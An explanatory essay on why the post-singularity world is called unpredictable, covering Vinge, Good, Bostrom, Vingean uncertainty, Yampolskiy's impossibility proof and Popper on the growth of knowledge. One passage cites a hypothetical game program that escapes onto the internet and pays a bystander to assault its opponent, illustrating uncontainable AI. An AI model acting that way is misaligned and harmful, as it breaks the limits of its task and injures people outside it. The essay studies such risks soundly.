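# Why predictions about a post-singularity world are called unanswerable, and what can still be said

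## What "the singularity" means

The singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds more intelligent than any human come into existence, usually as machines. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The takeoff is the period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many writers add that nobody can predict anything useful about the world after the singularity, and some define the word by that unpredictability. The claim matters in practice because anyone who wants to prepare for such a world, or to prevent it, relies on some prediction about it.

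### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is not well behaved. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because it has no value there and grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for places, such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down.

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes Ulam's paraphrase that the ever faster progress of technology seems to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge notes that von Neumann appears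 to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. The remark is also not about prediction, since a way of life can end even when people have a fair idea of what will replace it.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, introduced superhuman intellect to the discussion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile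 enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His whole argument forecasts what would follow from building such a machine, and he did not suggest that forecasting must stop at that point.

That hint came from Vinge, who argued in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 that society and technology would change profoundly once people had built minds greater than their own. According to the Wikipedia article *Technological singularity*, he compared the change to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. Ten years later he made a longer case at a NASA symposium. He said superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, through close links between people and machines, or through biology, and that the main consequence would be speed. Animals adapt only as fast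 as natural selection allows, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

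The argument about speed is a reasonable one for rapid change, but there is much less support for the further claim that every model would fail. Vinge admits that he has only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen in the days or months after the event. Yet the same paper describes the world that supposedly cannot be described, so he can hardly have meant that *all* models must be discarded. He thinks that world would still have plenty of niches for minds of about human ability, working inside devices or as components of larger minds, and that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a society of such components.

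Five years later, Vinge narrowed his claim while replying to comments in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge now argued only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" for its sense in physics and mathematical modelling, where it means a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, as it does in certain growth equations.

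On this reading, the model breaks down, and somebody may yet find a better one. A revised version of the essay, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, fits this reading because it says that "our old models" must be discarded, though that wording may be no more than copy-editing. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". But Vinge had not given up the stronger view. He called the mild form "very credible" and said that his intuition still favoured the strong one.

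### Three schools that do not fit together

By the 2000s, "singularity" referred to several theories. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong claim in each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much lies ahead | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
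| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; minds that improve on them will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before physics stops it | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

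Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend the historical curve of computing power to 2099 to predict what machines will do by then. If superhuman minds arrive before 2099, the forecaster is trying to outguess them, which is impossible according to the strong event horizon claim. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress should be faster than the old curve predicts once the minds doing the research run at the speed of transistors.

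The remaining conflict, which Yudkowsky does not spell out, is between the event horizon and the explosion. In his account, the explosion works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 1.1 others on average, one initial improvement leads to about 117 in the fiftieth generation. If each triggers only 0.9, the chain dies out after a total of about ten, counting the first. Anyone who claims that the real number exceeds one and that the process ends in superintelligence is predicting a good deal about what happens after machines overtake people, and so cannot consistently call that period absolutely unpredictable.

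*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence would transform society is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change, and only superficially one about the machines. This describes the dispute between the accelerating change and intelligence explosion schools fairly well, because both sides can accept the same record of chip speeds and still disagree about whether it is a guide to what happens once the designers are no longer human. It describes the event horizon thesis less well, because that thesis rests on a claim about what one mind can know of another, which is open to ordinary argument.

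The event horizon thesis is named after the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no signal can reach an outside observer. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461, says that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way qualitatively different from the results of any other technology. The metaphor leaves more room for prediction than its users intend, because general relativity still describes much of what happens to an object that falls through the horizon, even though an outsider cannot see it.

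Yudkowsky calls the event horizon the original meaning of "singularity" and credits Vinge with coining the term. Vinge credited von Neumann with using it earlier, but judging by Ulam's paraphrase, von Neumann's remark is closer to the idea of accelerating change.

### Unpredictable by definition

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, found three separate ideas in Vinge's term. Verticality is the idea that technological development becomes so fast that its graph is nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the creation of minds beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the idea that we know little about the world afterwards and that nobody can now get such knowledge. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether there would have been a singularity if development turned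 vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people's forecasts then came true. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other. Vinge answered that for him verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had divided the meanings differently at about the same time. For him, "singularity" could mean a transcension, in which humans change into something wholly different and unknowable; an inflexion point, when progress is fastest and begins to slow; or a prediction horizon, the date after which events become too strange for us to foresee or understand. A decade later Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, grouped the definitions as accelerating change, prediction horizon and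 intelligence explosion, which is close to Yudkowsky's list. A longer catalogue, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), traces the prediction horizon to either rapid change or superhuman intelligence. Rapid change shortens the time over which a forecast stays good, and could do so without any superhuman mind, whereas superhuman intelligence is supposed to make forecasting fail however slowly events move.

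If the singularity is defined as the point beyond which prediction fails, then "we cannot predict what happens after the singularity" is true by definition, just as "nobody can see past the limit of visibility" is. The statement gives no information about whether such a point will come or what would cause it. The claim that superintelligence would cause prediction to fail is substantive, and it might be false.

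In practice, writers switch between the two meanings within a single argument. A writer defines the singularity as the failure of prediction, argues from progress in AI that it is near, and concludes that the world a few decades from now is unknowable. The conclusion doesn't follow, because progress in AI is evidence that superintelligence is coming, not evidence about whether people could foresee its consequences.

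Yudkowsky argues that a thesis needs separate premises and conclusions. He uses this test to dismiss the inflexion-point definition, which names a moment but gives no reason to care about it. "The point where prediction fails" also fails the test. The event horizon thesis passes because it has a premise (minds smarter than ours) and a conclusion (we cannot predict what they bring about), connected by an argument that can be examined. It therefore makes sense to keep "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and to treat the failure of prediction as a separate claim about it.

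Some writers still make unpredictability part of the definition. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does this and denies that it conflicts with urgent warnings. It argues that we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas that we cannot now conceive, and therefore expect profound change without knowing its content. The defence works, but it depends on predicting that the changes will be profound, so only the details remain unpredictable.

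Bostrom complained that the definition creates a mental block. He added that if we believed we could know nothing about the later world, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could not anticipate the effects of anything we did. This is a good reason to want Unpredictability to be false and to examine it carefully before accepting it, but it does not show that Unpredictability is false.

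### Five kinds of answer

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that "predictable" is a weak requirement. Most predictions concern uncertain events, and calling such an event predictable means only that we do not assign equal probabilities to the possible outcomes. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence justified a very high probability that he would. With *n* possible outcomes, complete unpredictability would mean a probability of 1/*n* for each, so evidence that makes some outcomes more likely than others gives us a prediction of sorts.

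This test is too easy to pass on its own. Someone could divide the future into human extinction, coexistence with machines and merger with machines, and give each a probability of one third. Survival in some form would then have a probability of two thirds, even though nobody had learned anything about the future. The unequal probabilities must come from a reason, not from how someone happened to divide the possibilities.

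A question about the future can have at least five kinds of answer, which require very different amounts of knowledge. Take the question of how fast a superintelligent civilisation would spread through space (the figures here are only illustrations). A single forecast gives one outcome, such as half the speed of light. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance that the speed exceeds a tenth of light speed and a 30 per cent chance that it does not. A bound gives only a limit, which here is the speed of light. A conditional forecast gives the outcome if certain assumptions hold. For example, the civilisation keeps expanding if it wants as much matter as it can get and no rival stops it. An exclusion rules out an outcome, such as a live conversation between Earth and a colony ten light years away, because every reply would take twenty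 years to arrive.

The people in this history used most of these forms, often without saying which. Good's "more probable than not" is a crude probability distribution. Bostrom came close to a single forecast when he said that a superintelligence would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also made a conditional forecast that if its makers commit no serious mistake, a superintelligence will have the values they gave it and will shape the world to match. On this view, anyone trying to predict that world should study the likely makers.

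Even Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the mailing list, ranked the possible courses by likelihood. He thought the most probable was a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed computer systems. The second most probable was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. The ranking is a rough probability distribution, though Vinge called the exercise "really foolish" and it covers the routes to superintelligence more than the world beyond it.

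The strong event horizon thesis holds only if none of the five kinds of answer can be given. The best-known argument for it is that nobody can name a chess champion's next move without playing at the champion's level, but this applies directly only to single forecasts. Bounds and exclusions can hold whatever the champion does. Conditional forecasts depend on the link between assumption and result, and establishing that link may or may not require knowing the moves. Probability distributions are the hardest to defend because they require some reason to consider one outcome more likely than another, and every reason now available comes from a world that has never contained a superintelligence.

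## Why smarter minds and future discoveries resist prediction

Vernor Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction, before he developed it into a thesis. In 1966, the magazine *Analog* published his short story "Bookworm, Run!" Its hero, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, is a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence gained through surgery. The natural sequel would have followed the first human to get similar treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. When he tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

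To fully portray a character smarter than themselves, an author has to come up with the character's ideas. Writers can get around this by spending a month on a remark that the genius makes in a second. They can also report that she solved a problem and leave out the solution, describing what a smarter mind achieves without knowing how it does so.

Philosophers of history have run into the same obstacle without considering machines. Nobody can set out the next century's physics today, because it would then be this century's physics. Exactly predicting a discovery would amount to making it, and exactly predicting a smarter mind would amount to having its intelligence. The event horizon thesis relies on this form of argument, which applies only to exact predictions.

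### Predicting a chess machine

The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score as 3.5 to 2.5 in its history of computer chess.

1. Suppose a person can predict, in any position, the move that Deep Blue would make.
2. When she plays a game herself, she can then work out what Deep Blue would do in her place and make that move.
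3. By doing so she plays at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But she does not play as well as Deep Blue.
5. So there are positions in which she cannot predict its move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

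Step 5 does not imply that every move is unpredictable. If Deep Blue's queen is under attack and has only one safe square, a beginner can guess where it will go. An observer could even predict most of the moves and still be a much worse player. Suppose she has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each move correctly, independently of the others, and Deep Blue makes 40 moves in a game. The chance that she predicts all of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, and any move she misses may decide the game.

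A reader's comment below the Arbital entry objects that a person could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program on paper, line by line, and arrive at its exact move. The objection is correct, but the work would take far too long. If a machine examines a hundred million positions a second and a person needs one second for each, a single second of the machine's work would keep the person busy for more than three years, and a prediction that arrives three years after the move is useless. The principle therefore still holds in practice, as a claim about limited computing power rather than about what is logically possible.

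### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it chose them, because they had built it to select positions from which it was likely to win. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less able to predict its next move but more confident that it will win. Writers on AI alignment use the term Vingean uncertainty for being unable to predict a smarter agent's exact actions while being confident of their outcome.

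A chess player can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves. This can look like a contradiction, because the moves determine the result. An imaginary opponent called RandomBlue illustrates the puzzle. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the player assigns a probability to every legal move. If she has no idea what it will do, she might give each of 20 legal moves 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

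A much simpler game shows that she can reasonably expect both. Suppose there are ten turns, and on each turn the player chooses between two moves, one of which keeps the game won while the other loses it. The observer cannot tell which is which, so she gives each a probability of one half. Deep Blue can tell, so it makes the good move every time and wins. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin on each turn, so its probability of getting through all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The observer's beliefs about the move alone are the same whichever of them is playing, but her beliefs about the move and its quality together differ, because Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good and RandomBlue's does not.

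Her uncertainty is unusual because she knows the rules of the game, which determine which move is good, and lacks only the computing power to work it out. An observer with unlimited computing power would find the good move every time and give it a probability of 1. If RandomBlue chose its moves using that observer's probabilities, it would also make the good move every time, and nobody could tell the two players apart. She can therefore coherently be sure of the result and unsure of the moves, but only because she, like every human chess player, cannot work out all the consequences of what she already knows.

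The observer should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought had a 2 per cent chance, she should suspect that it has found something she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the random draw has probably produced a bad move, and she can expect to win sooner.

How far this applies outside chess depends on why the observer is confident. In chess, she knows the machine's goal because its programmers chose it. She also needs to know that the machine is much stronger than its opponent, which was far from obvious in 1997, when Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Its programmers could be sure that it would try to win, but not that it would succeed. If two equally strong programs play each other, an outsider can predict neither the moves nor the winner. A world of competing superintelligences might resemble that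 match more than a match against a beginner. Any predictions about it would have to be based on what every competitor must do to compete.

### Simple games and the open world

Noughts and crosses is too simple for Vinge's Principle to apply. Anyone who has learned the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even a superhuman opponent can do no better than draw, as Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability*. The result is predictable, but the opponent's exact moves may still be hard to guess. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides play well, so the opponent might choose any of them.

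This exception holds only while the game is a closed domain, meaning that the player can use nothing outside it. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts and crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio transmitter, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face, actions that the game's rules do not cover.

He calls the general condition cognitive uncontainability. An agent is uncontainable in a domain, relative to us, when we cannot consider all its possible strategies and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but its physical behavior is containable because she knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. Superior intelligence is the classic cause but not the only possible one. A machine that is less competent than people overall may still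 surprise them by searching among options that they find hard to handle. A surprising answer alone is therefore poor evidence that a machine is smarter than the person it surprised.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when it can win by means that we could not have invented and would not recognise if we saw them. For example, someone in the eleventh century could understand how running river water over a house's surfaces might cool it. But if you showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a demonstration, he would not recognise it as a solution because he would lack the facts needed to see why it works.

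The rules of chess are complete and public, so a stronger player knows more about their consequences but no extra rules. We know only some of the rules of the real world. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes considerations on both sides from Arbital's contributors. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. On the other hand, we know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. These points are compatible because they concern different domains, and we understand the chemistry of lead far better than we understand human psychology, where Arbital's contributors expect strong uncontainability.

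The air conditioner example also shows a limit of Vingean uncertainty. If the eleventh-century observer learned that engineers a thousand years later would want cool houses, he could predict with some confidence that they would have them, but not that some of the refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. Chess moves matter only for their effect on the result, whereas actions outside chess have other consequences. Yampolskiy argues that the great majority of paths to any desirable state are undesirable and unsafe. Even someone who knew that a superintelligence would achieve its goal would therefore know only one feature of the resulting world.

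### An impossibility proof and its reach

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the chess argument as a formal impossibility result, with a proof by contradiction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals.

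1. Suppose that unpredictability is false, so that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Being able to make the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, however, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so it is false.

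Step 3 follows only if the person can predict all of the superintelligence's decisions, in every situation and early enough to act on them. She could then match it decision for decision. Predicting only some of its decisions doesn't show how smart she is. For example, a child can be sure that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. So the proof rules out predicting every decision, but it doesn't rule out predicting all but one.

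Step 3 also assumes that she makes her predictions by her own reasoning. Someone with a copy of the superintelligence could give it the same inputs and see what it did, without becoming any cleverer. Or the superintelligence might publish its plans and stick to them, perhaps because others will cooperate only with a partner they can predict. Similarly, train passengers can use a timetable to predict departures, though most of them couldn't run a railway. One could reply that reading a timetable is not prediction in the relevant sense. That seems fair, but the result then covers only predictions people make by out-thinking the system.

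Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says his result does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, and that the limit is strongest for superintelligence in novel domains. He also allows that people might learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty, though not all the steps towards it.

Bostrom's advice to study the likely makers of a superintelligence rests on a method from his survey of what remains predictable, which is to list the values that the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each set of values defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour, and the world will probably settle into one of these states. This is Vingean uncertainty on the scale of a civilisation, since the goal determines the final state but nobody can foresee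 the steps that lead to it. As in chess, the prediction works only if somebody knows the goals and no rival is strong enough to block them.

Another example in the survey comes from physics, where Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find a later state in full detail is to run every step. They showed that a coarser automaton, which ignores the small-scale details, can still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such a system. This proves that unpredictable details do not always make the large-scale pattern unpredictable, but it does not show whether a civilisation has large-scale patterns of this kind.

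Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This can hold only for actions, not for results. The further a chess program surpasses its human opponent, the more its moves surprise that opponent, but the less surprising its win becomes. Even for actions the rule is doubtful, because a beginner's blunders can surprise a master.

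Anyone who builds a machine smarter than themselves must therefore approve the design without knowing exactly what the machine will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do, as Arbital points out. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, although people can make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. But the proof does not show that complete safety is impossible. People could not foresee Deep Blue's moves, but they knew the moves would be legal. A system might likewise act unexpectedly yet always stay within safe limits, although finding such limits and guaranteeing that the system keeps to them may be extremely hard.

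### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion without mentioning superior minds. His target was historicism, his name for the view that scientific laws allow us to predict the course of history, and Marxism was his chief example. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted this view on strictly logical grounds. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, sets out his argument in five steps, which come to this:

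1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived, and historicism collapses.

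The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper's short defence of it was that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. In papers of 1950 and again in *The Open Universe* (1982), he gave a stricter argument that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

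Suppose a machine needs an hour to find the answer to a problem. If it could predict that answer after ten minutes, it would already have the answer then and wouldn't need the full hour. This example is much cruder than Popper's own proof, but the idea is the same. Popper applied this reasoning to whole societies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Since no predictor can predict its own future results, no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

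The limit applies to self-prediction, and outsiders may do better. A teacher can often predict what her pupils will discover next week because she already knows it. A superintelligence might likewise be able to predict human discoveries. But people trying to predict a superintelligence's discoveries are like pupils trying to predict their teacher's research.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but do not have now, then nobody has it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they do not know. His reason is true by definition, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the students cannot answer.

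The criticism is logically correct but makes little practical difference. To draw a conclusion about history from the definition, Popper must also assume that people will learn important things that nobody now knows. Past experience supports that assumption very strongly, and the article accepts it as a good bet. But the assumption is itself a prediction about the course of history, much like Transpolitica's expectation of profound change.

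### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this kind of conceptual innovation among four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre identified in human affairs. Two others are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions and that social life resembles a game between players.

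MacIntyre said that his argument applies only to *radically* new concepts. He was answering the counterexample of Jules Verne, who wrote about flying machines before anybody had built an aeroplane. A flying machine does not qualify as radically new, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. This restriction saves the argument but makes it harder to use, because a forecaster cannot tell in advance how much of the future depends on radically new concepts and how much on new combinations of old ones.

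The Stone Age forecaster could more easily have predicted that people would one day find a way to move heavy loads with less effort. That describes what the wheel does without explaining how to make one. W. Brian Arthur's *The structure of invention* (2007) supports this way of forecasting. Arthur studied radically novel technologies such as radar and the turbojet, and described invention as linking a need with an effect that can satisfy it. The process may begin when existing methods don't meet a need and people look for a new principle. In such cases, a forecaster can know what the invention is for before anybody knows how it will work. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Similarly, many mathematicians were confident that Fermat's Last Theorem was true long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

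Knowing what people need doesn't help predict a discovery that begins with an unexpected effect, as Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays did in 1895. It also does little to help predict what comes after an invention. Someone who foresaw easier transport could not have foreseen gears or clockwork from that alone, because they depend on the solution being a wheel. The further a forecast runs past the first unknown invention, the more it depends on details the forecaster doesn't have. This is a more serious problem than the wheel paradox for predicting a world in which superintelligent minds make one discovery after another.

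Sometimes, though, people can predict a discovery in detail. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Le Verrier used Newton's mechanics to work out that irregularities in the orbit of Uranus could come from an unknown planet, and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, then found Neptune close to that position. Adams and Le Verrier had predicted the content of an observation that nobody had yet made, although a defender of Popper could argue that the discovery took place on paper and Galle only confirmed it. They could make the prediction because they had a well-tested law and a system it applied to.

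People can also know that certain discoveries will never happen. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any algebraic equation with whole-number coefficients, so nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The proof holds for mathematicians of any intelligence. Even without knowing what a superintelligence will discover, we know it will not find such a construction.

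### Conditions and trends

Popper left room for a good deal of prediction. He argued that scientists mostly make conditional forecasts and only rarely make unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they combine conditional forecasts with the knowledge that the conditions hold, and because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive. But he said his refutation was compatible with testing social theories, including economic ones, by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

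MacIntyre took a harder line in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that the subject matter of the social sciences lacks, so attempts to construct such explanations are bound to fail. Morrison (1972) rejected this position in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, observing that it would make any social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but thought its argument did not need to appeal to unpredictability. For Taylor, many human events are unpredictable because they consist partly in how the people involved interpret themselves. Whether a crowd storming a palace is a riot or a revolution, for example, depends partly on what its members think they are doing. If he is right, forecasters need the concepts of the people whose actions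 they want to predict. This brings back the problem of the wheel, which could only get worse if the participants were not human.

Trends are a weaker basis for forecasts than scientific laws. A law is universal, whereas a trend describes one run of events and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but he insisted that a trend needs an explanation before anyone can base a prediction on it. Extrapolating the growth of computing power therefore gives a conditional forecast, which holds if the causes of that growth, including human engineers, persist.

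The philosopher Herbert Marcuse gave another reply to Popper in *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of the book. He found the argument inconclusive because, he thought, scientific knowledge has changed the course of history only when society has accepted it, and society accepts what suits its needs and capabilities. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a device turned by steam, but it started no industrial revolution. On Marcuse's view, the effects of a discovery may be easier to predict than the discovery itself. That is reasonable for human societies, where inventors usually depend on other people to adopt their ideas, but it would matter less if a superintelligence could build and use its inventions without waiting for anyone.

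Popper's exemption for conditional predictions would also cover fewer predictions in such a world. Popper says his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. It therefore leaves most of life open to prediction in a farming village where methods barely change between generations. After superintelligence arrives, new knowledge might influence almost everything, so the argument applies more strongly to predictions about that world than to the Marxist prophecies he wrote it against. Conditional predictions would still be possible, but only if their assumptions covered the effects of new discoveries or their conclusions held whatever anyone discovered.

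## Whether humans could understand a post-singularity world

Some people who call the post-singularity world "unknowable" mean both that nobody can forecast it and that a human living in it could ask for an explanation and still not understand. These are different claims, because it is often possible to understand something without being able to predict it, or the reverse. Geologists understand how earthquakes happen but cannot say what day the next large one will strike Tokyo. A dog can predict a walk when its owner picks up the lead, but it has no idea why the owner never goes out during office hours. People in the Old Stone Age could not have described the wheel before it was invented, but they would have understood one soon after seeing it roll.

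Michael Nielsen remarked in 1998 that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability, although he took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". A participant in that year's mailing-list debate made a sharper distinction in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, but Vinge's worry, the participant argued, was about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". Science-fiction writers expect their projections to be wrong, but a writer who cannot project anything has no story. Vinge thought these writers may have been the first to feel the problem. His 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, describes them as running into "an opaque wall across the future".

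### The goldfish

Vinge compared humans trying to understand posthumans, the superhuman minds that might succeed us, to goldfish trying to understand humans. A goldfish could never work out what its owner does for a living, even if someone tried to explain it.

This comparison was at the centre of the debate that Hanson organised in 1998. Thirteen people wrote comments, and Vinge replied. He noticed that most of his earlier critics had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, whereas these critics mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

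Hanson himself objected that the goldfish comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which every creature finds those well above it incomprehensible. He thought the step to general language and abstract thought mattered far more than any other. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish belong to the restricted group and can't understand anything in the abstract, including other goldfish. Their failure to understand people is therefore little evidence about what a creature capable of abstract thought could understand.

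On this view, a mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another mind depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Hanson pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to us.

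The objection defeats the goldfish comparison as Vinge used it, but it doesn't rule out a further step above ours as large as the step to language. A goldfish can't notice that it lacks language, and we might likewise be unable to notice something we lack.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, considered the comparison of humans beside posthumans to insects beside humans. He said that insects probably have no understanding at all, but they do have a built-in model of the world. In a butterfly's model, any large animal is a possible threat, and this works well enough for dealing with humans. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have flourished in our company without knowing anything about our politics. So even if we are like insects beside posthumans, we may still be able to predict the parts of their behaviour that matter at our level.

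Finney's argument leaves room for some prediction but not for understanding, since a flea knows where to find blood and nothing else about the person. His examples are also all species that survived. The dodo had no fear of large animals, which was safe on Mauritius until sailors landed there. People worry about this situation, in which a simple model works for a very long time and then fails when a new kind of creature arrives.

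### Universal machines and universal explainers

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, tried to show that no further step exists. In the theory of computation, a universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can imitate such a machine. Sullivan therefore concluded that the difference between a human and a posthuman would be like that between computers with 4 kilobytes and 16 megabytes of memory, not like that between a computer and a wristwatch.

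Sullivan pictured all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a tree branching inside it. A superior mind might be born knowing the whole tree, as we seem to be born with a sense of number, and might quickly add several layers of branches. But those branches would still lie inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time could probably follow them. Sullivan concluded that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings share "the same area of comprehensibility". He set aside the question of why anything exists and admitted that if he was wrong, he might never find out.

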